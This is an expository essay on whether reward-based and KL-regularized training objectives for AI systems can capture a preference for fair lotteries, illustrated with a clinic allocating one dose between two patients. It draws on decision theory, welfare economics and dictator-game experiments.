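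If the outcomes are histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives a utility $u$ for whole histories exactly when the preferences satisfy its four axioms.

That utility may depend on the entire history, whereas reinforcement learning often uses a reward for each step that depends only on what just happened. To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t \cdot A$ mean that step $t$ happens first and a history drawn from $A$ follows. The axiom requires that, for all $A$, $B$ and $t$,

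$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A,$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The simplest case is $\gamma(t) = 1$. A person who faces an even chance of two histories then doesn't mind which of them gets the extra step at the front, even if this delays the better one. In general, putting $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the utility gap between them by $\gamma(t)$. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history has the form

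$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

in which each step adds its own reward and discounts whatever comes later.

A second clinic example separates the fifth axiom from independence. Suppose the clinic gets one dose on Monday and another on Tuesday, and raters want each patient to get one, in either order. If Ana gets Monday's dose, they prefer Ben for Tuesday, and if Ben gets it, they prefer Ana. The step-by-step formula can't express this, because Monday's step can shrink the gap in value between Tuesday's two options but can't reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure and show that it violates the fifth axiom. A developer can easily fix the problem by adding Monday's recipient to what the system observes on Tuesday. A score for whole histories doesn't need this fix, because it can give 1 to the two histories in which each patient gets a dose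 and 0 to the others.

Preferring to take turns is therefore compatible with independence, but preferring to toss a coin for a single dose isn't. Keeping a longer record of who got what doesn't change this, because even a score for the whole history can at best rank the toss equal to giving the dose directly to one person.

The fifth axiom imposes no restriction when a chatbot's reward model scores complete responses, so only the original four matter in that case. The fifth axiom does matter for systems like the simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues trained, whose reward model scored individual steps.

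A developer might try to improve on a single score by using several. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner about preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity. A list of scores in order of priority represents such preferences. One compares options by the mean of the top score and uses the next score only to break ties. With safety as the top score, this suits someone who won't accept any extra chance of a disaster for any amount of ordinary reward.

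If raters are indifferent between $A$ and $B$, the list still can't rank the coin toss between Ana and Ben above either outcome. The two outcomes must match on every score in the list, so the coin toss has the same averages. This is true even if the top score is called "fairness", as long as it depends only on who gets the dose. Constraints on averages work differently, and Bowling and colleagues give an example in which such a constraint violates independence.

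### Scoring whole lotteries

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective by which rankings of policies each can produce. Some score each trajectory and rank policies by their mean score. Others score a policy's whole lottery over trajectories, so averaging is only one of many possible rules.

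They use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to describe the difference. Suppose an environment allows only finitely many trajectories. If no trajectory score reproduces a ranking of lotteries, that ranking must violate continuity or independence. (The other two axioms hold automatically, because Subramani and colleagues only consider complete and transitive rankings.)

One of their examples is an objective that requires a certain trajectory to occur with probability at least one half and makes no distinction between probabilities above that. A trajectory score can't express this, because if the trajectory scores higher than its alternatives, raising its probability always raises the mean score. In the clinic, "give Ana at least an even chance" has this form.

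This objective violates independence. Suppose one lottery gives Ana a 60% chance of the dose and another gives her 40%. Only the first meets the target, so it ranks higher. If each is mixed half and half with a lottery in which Ben always gets the dose, Ana's chances fall to 30% and 20%. Both mixtures miss the target, so they tie, but under independence the mixture containing the first lottery would still rank higher.

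Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives like this are reasonable. They suggest that if people's preferences over trajectory lotteries ought to satisfy continuity and independence, there may be little to gain from anything more expressive than a trajectory score. A defender of fair chances would have to deny that people's preferences ought to satisfy both conditions.

### How the KL penalty favors randomizing

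Developers seldom maximize expected reward alone, and the KL penalty breaks the linearity proof. For a single prompt, we can make the penalized objective look like an ordinary mean by folding the penalty into a new reward,

$$r'(y) = \hat r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

But as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out, the new reward depends on the policy. The more often the policy picks Ana, the lower the reward for picking Ana. The proof requires each outcome's score to stay the same whatever its probability.

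Suppose $A$ and $B$ both have reward $r$ and the reference policy picks each patient half the time. The penalty for "always Ana" or "always Ben" is $\beta \ln 2$, so each scores about $r - 0.69\beta$. The coin toss matches the reference policy, so it has no penalty and scores $r$. The penalized objective therefore ranks the two patients equally and the toss strictly above both, as a rater with a fair-chance preference would.

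To see whether this has anything to do with fairness, we need the best policy in general. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. The probabilities must sum to one, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$\hat r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

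Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ and taking exponentials gives the tilted reference policy from earlier, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this back into the objective yields the complete ranking:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

A policy's score falls in proportion to its divergence from $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. $\pi^*$ also gives some probability to every response that the reference policy might produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this property to argue that a policy trained this way can't collapse onto a single option at the optimum.

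The table applies the formula to the clinic. A positive gap means that Ana has the higher learned reward.

| Reference policy, Ana to Ben | Reward gap | $\beta$ | Best policy, Ana to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | any | 50 to 50 |
| 80 to 20 | 0 | any | 80 to 20 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 88 to 12 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 97 to 3 |
| 80 to 20 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 50 to 50 |

When the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is the same for both patients and cancels, so the best policy is the same as the reference policy at any $\beta$. If the reference policy favors Ana 80 to 20, perhaps only because her name tends to come first on the form, the best policy is also an 80 to 20 lottery in her favor, even though the raters are indifferent between the patients.

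When the reference policy favors Ana 80 to 20, tossing a fair coin and always giving Ana the dose both have a KL divergence of about 0.22 from it, so the objective ranks them equally. If the reference policy favors Ana any more strongly, the objective ranks always giving her the dose above tossing the coin.

With an even reference policy, a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.05$, Ana's odds rise by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, which gives her about an 88% chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same gap means that raters pick Ana only 52.5% of the time. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that when the penalty is weak, a small gap can move a lot of probability, so small errors in the reward become large errors in the policy.

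In the last row of the table, the reference policy favors Ana 80 to 20. To get an even lottery from it, the learned reward would have to favor Ben by $\beta \ln 4$, or about 0.07, so raters who don't care which patient gets the dose would have to appear to prefer Ben.

The reference policy also determines how often the system uses an outside device, such as a coin. Suppose the system can answer "Ana", "Ben" or "toss a coin", and the reward depends only on who gets the dose and is the same for either person. All three answers then have the same expected reward, so if the reference policy proposes a toss 1% of the time, the best policy does too.

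The randomness therefore depends on the reference policy and is fair only when that policy happens to be fair. Two papers on the variety of AI outputs support this. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress that the reward, the reference policy, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the target distribution, which can be narrow even when rewards are equal. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports experiments in which the penalty preserved a wide variety of answers when the reference policy's own answers were varied.

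### When training breaks the tie

Without a penalty, expected reward ties every split between Ana and Ben, and the path that training takes decides between them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study this in an idealized model in which the policy picks an outcome directly and training follows the gradient of expected reward. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$, and let $a_i$ be its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Then

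$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

If treating Ana and treating Ben are the only outcomes and have equal rewards, both $a_i$ are zero and the odds don't change. Now suppose the dose can also expire unused, with reward 0 against 1 for treating either patient. If the policy starts at 50% Ana, 30% Ben and 20% waste, the average reward is 0.8, so $a_i$ is 0.2 for each patient. The right-hand side is then $0.10 - 0.06$, which is positive, so the policy comes to favor Ana over Ben as it learns not to waste the dose.

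The expected-reward objective ranks all splits between Ana and Ben equally. This collapse comes from maximizing the objective with gradient steps that are larger for outcomes the policy already favors. Sinha and colleagues overstate the objective's role when they call the collapse a consequence of the objective itself.

Their remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. The policy can then settle where probabilities are proportional to rewards, which gives Ana and Ben even odds whatever the starting point. This is less attractive for a learned reward, because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, and moving it changes the odds. Rewards of 1 and 2 lead to odds of 33 to 67, but adding 10 to both changes the odds to 48 to 52.

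### Preference games are linear too

Some training methods do without a learned reward. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe, a policy plays a game against an opponent policy and wins when people prefer its response. Write $\Pr(y \succ y')$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The policy's chance of winning is

$$\Pr(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\Big[\sum_{y'} \pi'(y')\,\Pr(y \succ y')\Big].$$

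For a fixed opponent $\pi'$, the bracket is the average win rate of response $y$ against that opponent, which is a fixed number for each $y$. The formula is then an expected reward with win rates in place of $\hat r$, and the linearity proof applies unchanged. A mixture of two policies therefore can't do better than both against any given opponent.

The full method looks for the policy with the best result against its worst opponent. This can favor randomizing because the worst-case result isn't linear in the policy's probabilities. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer response $a$ to $b$, two-thirds prefer $b$ to $c$, and two-thirds prefer $c$ to $a$. Any single response wins only a third of the time against the one that beats it, while a policy that chooses among the three with equal probability wins half the time against every opponent.

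This randomness comes from cycles in majority preferences, which can't occur with two patients. If all the raters are indifferent between Ana and Ben, every policy wins half the time against every other, so the toss still ties with the rest. If 51% favor Ana, the method always picks her and Ben has no chance, because a response that beats every other by majority gets all the probability, as Halpern and colleagues explain. In practice, developers also add a KL penalty to these games, which brings back the influence of the reference policy.

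In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) call this linearity a strong hypothesis about how people judge distributions. They illustrate the problem with two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast. People might prefer a half-and-half mixture to either policy because it does acceptably on both criteria. They propose asking people about each criterion separately and assuming linearity only within a criterion.

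They also tested mixtures on people. Among five driving policies, one was the overall favorite in pairwise comparisons. In a second round, 66% of 41 people preferred one mixture to this favorite, but 71% preferred the favorite to another mixture. A linear model would predict that neither mixture could win a majority against the favorite, since no single policy in either mixture did.

This is weaker evidence against linearity than it first appears. The car drew a new policy from the mixture every 18 time steps, in runs of 20 or 80 steps, so one drive could be partly cautious and partly quick. People were therefore judging drives that none of the original policies would have produced. As with the robot at the two junctions, expected reward can rank such a blend above all the original policies. Bhatia and colleagues also tested two mixtures and reported a p-value of 0.03 for the successful one,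 which would be about 0.06 after a standard correction for testing both.

### The training objective and the system's own goal

This algebra could be correct and still not describe a trained AI system. A training objective is a score that developers use to adjust a network, and the resulting system need not aim at that score, or at anything. Bowling and colleagues partly allow for this. In one version of their result, the preferences belong to a designer who sends a reward signal to a separate agent, so the axioms constrain the designer's preferences and not the agent's. They also distinguish expressing a goal from the behavior that emerges in pursuit of it.

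The objection is correct, and it concerns what a trained model does. It doesn't affect how the objective ranks "always Ana" against the coin toss, or which policy is optimal under a KL penalty, because both follow from the formula whatever happens inside the network. But neither result shows that a trained model's own choices between lotteries would satisfy independence. A model might draw lots just because people in its training text do, so tossing a coin for the dose isn't evidence that its training objective ranked tossing above choosing.

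The objective still influences the direction in which training changes the model. Subramani and colleagues compare entire rankings of policies, not just the best policy under each objective, partly because training often can't reach the best one and the ranking provides the signal along the way. Suppose a model starts out inclined to draw lots between Ana and Ben. If the two are exactly tied, expected reward gives no reason to change the habit. If noise in the raters' answers has left Ana slightly ahead, every round of training pushes the model away from drawing lots and toward Ana.

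## The preference for fair chances and the dispute over its rationality

Whether that push toward Ana does harm depends on whether raters have good reason to want the coin toss. If their preference is a mistake, like an error in adding up probabilities, an objective that leaves it out may serve them better. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether it is a mistake. The argument began with a theory of social welfare that ranks the clinic's options exactly as expected reward does.

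### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities is the core of an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one with the greatest total welfare. Harsanyi published it in 1955. It concerns an impartial social planner, whose preferences express what is best overall. Besides the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which it applies to the planner as well as to each person, its main premise is that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that the planner ranks lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum of people's utilities,

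$$W = \sum_i a_i u_i.$$

An impartial planner gives each patient's utility equal weight. If each patient has a utility of 1 with the dose and 0 without it, the total is 1 whether Ana or Ben gets the dose. The coin toss has an expected total of $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1$, so all three options tie.

Diamond objected in a 1967 comment. He was willing to accept the axioms for people choosing for themselves but not for the planner, because society also cares about how it arrives at a result. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) presents the objection with a single donated kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people judge a 50–50 lottery better than simply giving the kidney to either patient, because whoever goes without has at least had what Diamond called a "fair shake". This is the fair-chance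 preference from the clinic example.

In 1989, the economist Mark Machina illustrated the problem with a mother who has two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. A lottery in a hospital might be useful because it stops officials from favoring their friends. The mother already knows that she is impartial, so she must have some other reason for wanting to toss the coin.

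### From equal claims to indifference

As we have seen, independence requires anyone who is indifferent between the patients to be indifferent to the toss as well. That argument depends on three premises:

1. Ana's getting the dose is exactly as good as Ben's getting it.
2. Who gets the dose is a complete description of the outcome, so Ben's getting it after a toss is the same outcome as his getting it outright.
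3. The planner's preferences satisfy independence.

Someone who prefers the toss has to reject a premise. The first is hard to reject, because the patients' equal claims are the reason for holding a lottery. Some philosophers reject the second and count the lottery as part of the outcome, while Diamond rejected the third.

Rejecting independence isn't enough, however. A weaker condition called State Dominance leads to the same conclusion: if two options have equally good results however the world turns out, the options are equally good. Compare the toss with always choosing Ana:

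| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss for it | Ana gets the dose | Ben gets the dose |
| Always Ana | Ana gets the dose | Ana gets the dose |

The results are identical if the coin lands heads and equally good if it lands tails, so by State Dominance the two options tie.

Many theories that drop independence keep this condition. Lara Buchak's, for example, allows a rational person to give extra weight to bad outcomes, which can make the Allais choices rational. But *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) points out that on Buchak's theory a lottery can never be worth more than its best prize, so the theory can't justify preferring the toss either. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) extend the point to any theory that is "thoroughly ex post", meaning that it first scores each result without regard to its chance and then combines the scores. A person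 can therefore have good reasons to make the Allais choices but no reason to toss a coin for the dose.

### Whether past chances matter

Every toss ends with one patient treated and one not, so if a fair toss is worth having, it must still be worth something after the coin has landed. Economists usually assume that if you win a lottery and then learn that your chance of winning was one in ten billion, winning is no better for it. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, call this assumption Chance Neutrality: once we know whether something happened, its earlier chance of happening should make no difference to how good things are.

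They argue that reasonable people reject it. In one of their examples, Bob's father has a spare watch and plans to give it to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but the plan outrages him. His father then tosses a coin instead, and Bob is satisfied. Since Bob doesn't want the watch, he can't value the chance as a means of getting it. And if he loses, he thinks it much better to have lost a fair toss than never to have had a chance.

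One could object that Bob wants the chance only as a means to being treated as an equal by his father. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that having the chance is part of being treated as an equal. Their reply is mostly convincing, although the father could also have treated his children equally by keeping the watch. If one of them is going to end up with it, a coin toss is the way to treat them equally.

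Their main result connects Chance Neutrality to expected utility. Let $L$ be the statement that Ana and Ben each have a 50% chance of the dose, let $V$ measure how desirable it is for a statement to be true, and let $P$ measure how strongly the person believes it. Stefánsson and Bradley use the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of a statement is an average over the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is:

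$$V(L) = V(L \text{ and } A)\,P(A \mid L) + V(L \text{ and } B)\,P(B \mid L).$$

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule called the Principal Principle, under which people who know the chance of an event should believe in the event to exactly that degree. This makes both probabilities in the formula 1/2. By Chance Neutrality, Ana's getting the dose after a fair toss is exactly as desirable as Ana's getting it, so $V(L \text{ and } A) = V(A)$, and likewise for Ben. Substituting gives

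$$V(L) = \tfrac12 V(A) + \tfrac12 V(B).$$

The same steps work for any number of outcomes and any chances, so the value of a lottery is the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Stefánsson and Bradley call this property Linearity.

Anyone who thinks the toss is better than either sure allocation must reject one of these two principles. Rejecting the Principal Principle would be strange. Suppose Alice knows that one free lottery has a 30% chance of paying \$100 and another has a 20% chance, but she is 20% confident of winning the first and 30% confident of winning the second. She would then pick the lottery she knows is less likely to pay. So someone with a fair-chance preference must reject Chance Neutrality and say that Ben's getting the dose after a fair toss is better than his getting it outright.

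Stefánsson and Bradley argue that a rational person may do this because rationality doesn't require Linearity. They rely on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose \$100 or gain \$110, however rich they were. If Linearity holds and their caution comes entirely from valuing each extra dollar less than the last, they must also refuse a 50–50 bet to lose \$1,000 or gain any amount, however large. It seems sensible to refuse the first bet but accept the second if the gain is large enough, so Linearity looks too strict.

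This is a good argument about money, but it offers little support for tossing coins between patients. Someone could accept Rabin's theorem and still think that a lost toss is worth nothing to Ana. Stefánsson and Bradley also say that they are arguing against Chance Neutrality, not independence, since a person can value chances for their own sake and still satisfy the axiom. A person with a fair-chance preference violates the axiom, at least while outcomes include only who gets the dose.

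In another of Stefánsson and Bradley's examples, two cancer patients have equal claims to treatment, and treating both would be twice as good as treating one. The choice is between treating one for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of treating both and a 50% chance of treating neither. Under Linearity, the options are equally good. Some people prefer the certain treatment because they can't accept the risk of treating nobody, while others prefer the gamble because it gives both patients a chance. They concede that the example assumes we can say how much better one outcome is than another without thinking about lotteries. A committed expected utility theorist would deny this.

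### Why an even lottery would be best

Rejecting Chance Neutrality does not settle which chances are valuable. Bob wants an equal chance, while a mountaineer in another of Stefánsson and Bradley's examples wants some risk of death because a climb without danger seems worthless to her. To explain the preference for fairness, we need a reason to prefer 50–50 chances to 80–20 chances, and 80–20 chances to certainty for one person.

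Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, propose that chances have diminishing marginal value. The first few percentage points of a chance are worth more than the last few, so a 50% chance of the dose is worth more than half as much as a certain dose. If a chance $p$ is worth $\sqrt{p}$, for example, giving Ana the dose outright is worth $1 + 0 = 1$, an 80–20 lottery about $0.89 + 0.45 = 1.34$, and an even toss about $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41$. The even toss has the highest total for any curve that flattens in this way.

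If the curve describes the patients' own values, each of them thinks a half chance is worth more than half the good. That would be surprising in people who dislike risk. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) also find that the leading alternatives to expected utility theory usually don't support the fair-chance preference when used to describe individuals' attitudes to risk. But the curve could instead describe the values of the planner, who wants to spread chances evenly for the same reason one might want to spread money evenly. The patients' attitudes to risk then don't matter. This seems to describe the clinic's raters better, because they are judging a choice between other people.

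In *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, Stefánsson (2015) explains the value of a fair chance in terms of what could have happened. If Ben wins the toss, it is still true that Ana would have had the dose if the coin had landed the other way. This would not be true if the clinic had simply picked Ben.

### How many people share chances

Philosophers' examples don't show how common the preference is. Most of the experimental evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to share with another, who has no say. Dictators who share money may simply dislike unequal results, so to isolate a concern for chances, experimenters offer a single prize that only one player can win and let the dictator divide the chances of winning it.

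If dictators rank lotteries by the average value of the results, giving away a chance $p$ is worth

$$(1-p)\,u(\text{I win}) + p\,u(\text{the other player wins}).$$

If the dictator prefers to win, even slightly, this falls as $p$ rises, so the dictator would keep the whole chance. Anyone who gives some of it away either cares about chances or has another motive, such as wanting to look kind.

Michal Krawczyk and Fabrice Le Lec ran this experiment with 128 people, mostly students, in Amsterdam in 2007. Le Lec (2019) reprints the study in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*. Each dictator had ten tokens to divide. In some rounds, each token was worth a tenth of a cash prize. In others, it gave a 10% chance of being the only winner. In the rest, it gave a 10% chance of winning, but each player had a separate draw, so both could win or both could lose.

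About half the dictators were completely selfish. Krawczyk and Le Lec looked more closely at the 35 who gave away at least one token in the rounds where tokens were money. When both players' prizes were €20, these 35 gave away an average of 2.43 tokens as money, 1.98 in the separate draws and 1.34 in the draw with one winner. So they gave away some chance of a prize that only one player could win, but 1.34 tokens is a 13% chance, well below 50%.

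Krawczyk and Le Lec also sorted the 35 people by motive. About 32% clearly responded only to chances, giving away roughly as much whether the players shared a draw or had separate ones. Another 15% clearly responded only to results, keeping nearly everything when only one player could win. Of the rest, 25% fitted both descriptions and 28% fitted neither. So only about 11 people clearly cared about chances alone, even under fairly lenient sorting rules.

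Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, used a similar design with 152 students at the University of Maryland, half of them dictators. They adapt Machina's example of the mother by making her one of the two people who could get the treat. Each dictator had 100 tokens. In the task with one winner, each token was a 1% chance of a \$10 prize, and 57% of dictators gave the other player no chance, while only 16% chose an even lottery. When the tokens were money, 50% gave nothing and 22% split them evenly. The differences between the two tasks weren't statistically significant.

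Brock and colleagues concluded that people care about both chances and results, partly because dictators gave less when the other player received a lottery ticket instead of money. In a 2016 comment, Krawczyk and Le Lec argued that a concern for chances alone might explain this. Dictators may have assumed the other player disliked risk and so would get less out of a ticket. They may also have been stingier because a player who won nothing couldn't tell whether the dictator had been mean or the draw unlucky. Brock, Lange and Ozbay responded in *Dictating the Risk* (2016). Both teams agree that a concern for results alone can't explain the data.

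More recent evidence suggests the preference may be more common. *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Feldman and López Vargas, 2023) gave subjects choices in four settings designed to separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to other people. Most subjects sought fair chances, and most also changed how much risk they took because of the inequality that risk could produce.

People also tend to accept fair lotteries that affect them. In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) studied bargaining games in which one player can reject a proposal. They found that fairness of procedure is distinct from fairness of allocation but linked to it. In a working-paper version, *Fair Procedures. Evidence from Games Involving Lotteries*, they report that an unbiased lottery produced much the same pattern of acceptance and rejection as an unbiased allocation.

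These numbers don't measure the share of raters who would want a coin toss between Ana and Ben, because dictators have to give up some of their own chances to be fair and raters wouldn't. A student who keeps a \$10 prize might still want a hospital to hold a lottery for a kidney. But a dictator who gives away a token or two may only be avoiding guilt. Krawczyk and Le Lec mention an earlier experiment, by Karni, Salmon and Sopher, that is closer to the clinic case because subjects could give up a little of their own expected payoff to make a procedure fairer between two other people. A survey of impartial judges with nothing at stake would be better evidence. For now, it is safest to assume that a substantial number of raters have the preference and a substantial number don't.

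### Why not toss again?

The best-known argument against the preference concerns what happens after the toss. Suppose Ben wins and Ana asks the clinic to toss again. Before the first toss, the clinic preferred tossing to giving Ben the dose. The patients' needs haven't changed and the coin is still fair, so it seems the clinic should prefer tossing now. But if it agrees and Ana wins, Ben can make the same request, and nobody gets the dose as long as the clinic keeps agreeing.

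The economist Peter Hammond developed the general version of this argument in the 1980s. It combines three requirements:

- Consequentialism: a choice at any moment should depend only on what can still happen. (In ethics the word has a broader meaning.)
- Reduction: a person should rank plans in the same way as the one-off lotteries that the plans amount to.
- Dynamic consistency: a person should carry out the plan they chose at the start.

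By reduction, a clinic with a fair-chance preference starts by choosing the plan "toss, then treat the winner". Once Ben has won, it can again either treat Ben or toss, the same options it had at the start. By consequentialism, it should choose as it did before and toss again, which breaks the plan. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* and other accounts of Hammond's argument add that only people who maximize expected utility can meet all the requirements, given some more technical assumptions.

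Bradley and Stefánsson give a version in which acting on the preference also reduces the benefit. The clinic can give the dose outright to a third patient, Farah, or it can toss a coin between Ana and Ben, but the toss slightly reduces the winner's benefit, say from 1 to 0.95. A clinic that cares enough about spreading chances will choose the toss. If Ben wins, however, the clinic can still switch to Farah and gain 0.05.

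A short-sighted clinic tosses the coin and then gives the dose to Farah, which makes the toss pointless. A clinic that looks ahead sees that it will switch and gives Farah the dose at the start. On this view, people who prefer fair chances and plan sensibly would never act on that preference in such cases. A third kind, the resolute clinic, sticks to its plan.

Machina replies that the mother should refuse to toss again. In his story, her son gets her to put in writing that she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. He loses the toss, shows her the note and demands another. She tells him that he has had his chance. Machina thinks she is being consistent, and that the mistake lies in consequentialism, which requires her to ignore the fact that the coin could have landed the other way. People who value fair chances care about that fact, so anyone who applies this rule to them has already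 assumed that they are wrong.

This reply answers the demand for a second toss, but it doesn't fully explain why the mother should still care about a chance that has passed. Unlike her, many people in laboratory experiments choose the option with fairer chances before a lottery, then switch to the option with fairer results once they know the outcome.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice more generally, arguing that people can make a plan, recognize that it is the best one available, and carry it out because they chose it. Teddy Seidenfeld instead accepted that people who reject independence will sometimes abandon their plans. He held that this isn't irrational, because a plan that someone won't carry out was never really available to them.

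*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that Hammond's argument fails whether people value lotteries only for their possible results or value some for their own sake. In the first case, they have no reason to abandon a good plan halfway through, so they can be resolute. In the second, the options they face after the toss really are different from those they faced before it, so changing their minds isn't clearly a mistake. The paper deals mainly with the Allais choices. Machina's mother and Bob seem to fit the second case, since they want a fair chance for its own sake, but that shows only that switching would be excusable, not why they should honor the toss.

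Bradley and Stefánsson do try to show this. A fair toss benefits Ana and Ben by giving each of them a chance, and part of that benefit doesn't depend on who wins. But they get it only if the clinic follows the result. If the clinic gives the dose to Farah whatever happens, neither of them ever had a chance. Once Ben has won the toss, the clinic has a current reason to treat him, because doing anything else would destroy that benefit. A clinic that looks ahead can predict that it will honor the toss, so it can sensibly choose to toss.

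A toss that the clinic was always going to ignore was only for show, so it is less odd than it may seem that an action now could destroy a benefit given earlier. The argument is less convincing if the clinic fully intended to honor the toss and then unexpectedly changed its mind, because Ana and Ben did, in some sense, have a chance before the change.

The same reasoning explains why Ana shouldn't get a second toss. Suppose the clinic tosses again only if Ben wins the first time. Ana then gets the dose if she wins the first toss or if she loses it and wins the second, so her chance is

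$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac34,$$

and Ben's is only 1/4. Letting Ana toss again would undo the fairness that was the reason for tossing in the first place. If the clinic instead planned to toss twice and count only the second result, both patients would still have a 50% chance, and the first toss would merely waste time. The chances that matter are those given by the clinic's whole plan. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention a simpler explanation, that Ben owns the dose once he has won it and Ana no longer has a claim.

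Training objectives for AI systems rank whole policies, which are plans of this kind. A developer who compares "toss once and treat the winner" with "toss again whenever Ben wins" can see that only the first gives even chances. The problem of changing one's mind comes up only if the system, or the method that trains it, reconsiders partway through a run and looks only at what can still happen.

Another complaint is that people with this preference sometimes avoid free information. If the clinic learns how the coin landed before deciding which patient gets heads, it can no longer use that coin to be fair, so it would rather not look. Not looking is part of holding a fair lottery, even though avoiding information is usually a sign of muddled thinking. Examiners might prefer not to see the names on the papers they grade for the same reason.

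Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend every violation of independence this way. Someone who makes the Allais choices to avoid risk has no reason to care about a risk that has already passed. They suggest that such a person should instead reject reduction, because learning some results before choosing can change which risks are avoidable. Hammond's argument therefore needs a separate answer in each case, and the answer for fair chances is that the past toss still matters.

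### The case for counting only results

None of this shows that a chance Ana lost is worth anything to her. On the ex post view, we should judge a lottery only by the results it might produce. After the toss, Ben recovers and Ana doesn't, just as if the clinic had picked Ben. The economist Paul Samuelson defended a condition close to independence on similar grounds in 1952. He argued that because a coin can't land both heads and tails, what would have happened on heads shouldn't affect how we judge what happens on tails. The philosopher John Broome later asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does.

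In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this conflates the idea that only what actually happens matters with the idea that we can judge what happens on heads separately from what happens on tails. They show that neither idea implies the other without further assumptions, so Broome's question, even if compelling, is not a full argument for independence. But the first idea alone casts doubt on the toss, because it means that Ana's lost chance adds nothing to the result.

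People who hold the ex post view can still support lotteries in practice. A public draw can prevent favoritism and save the loser from feeling slighted. These benefits are themselves results, and they would disappear if everyone already trusted the clinic and nobody minded how it chose. They can also answer the claim that Ana deserves a chance. Luck already determines which patients fall ill and which of them arrive on a day when the clinic has only one dose. If chances are valuable in themselves, it isn't obvious why a final coin toss should count when the earlier luck doesn't. Bob would probably reply that his father controls the toss but not the earlier luck. Fairness would then depend on how the father treats Bob, not simply on the size of Bob's chance.

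Nor does the ex post view ignore inequality. Suppose the clinic must choose between two lotteries. One is the usual toss for a single dose. The other is a delivery with a 50% chance of bringing two doses and a 50% chance of bringing none. Each patient has a 50% chance of treatment under either lottery, and the expected number of patients treated is one. Someone who looks only at each person's chances is therefore indifferent. Now suppose a planner scores each result by the number of patients treated, minus a penalty $c$ whenever one patient is treated and the other isn't. The toss always scores $1 - c$, while the delivery scores

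$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 1.$$

This planner prefers the delivery because it never leaves one patient behind. A planner who cares only about results can therefore care a great deal about equality and still satisfy independence.

The Amsterdam experiment suggests that ordinary people give some weight to this. Among the 35 dictators who shared money, the average gift was larger when both players could win than when only one could, even though each token gave a 10% chance in both cases. A view based only on chances doesn't predict that difference, and one based only on results doesn't predict that dictators would share the odds when only one player could win.

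Raters who dislike unequal results can show this by comparing sure outcomes, such as "both patients are treated" and "only Ana is treated". A learned reward can reflect their answers, subject to the earlier doubts about what differences in reward mean. But if those raters also want Ana and Ben to have an even chance when there is only one dose, comparisons of who got it can't show that.

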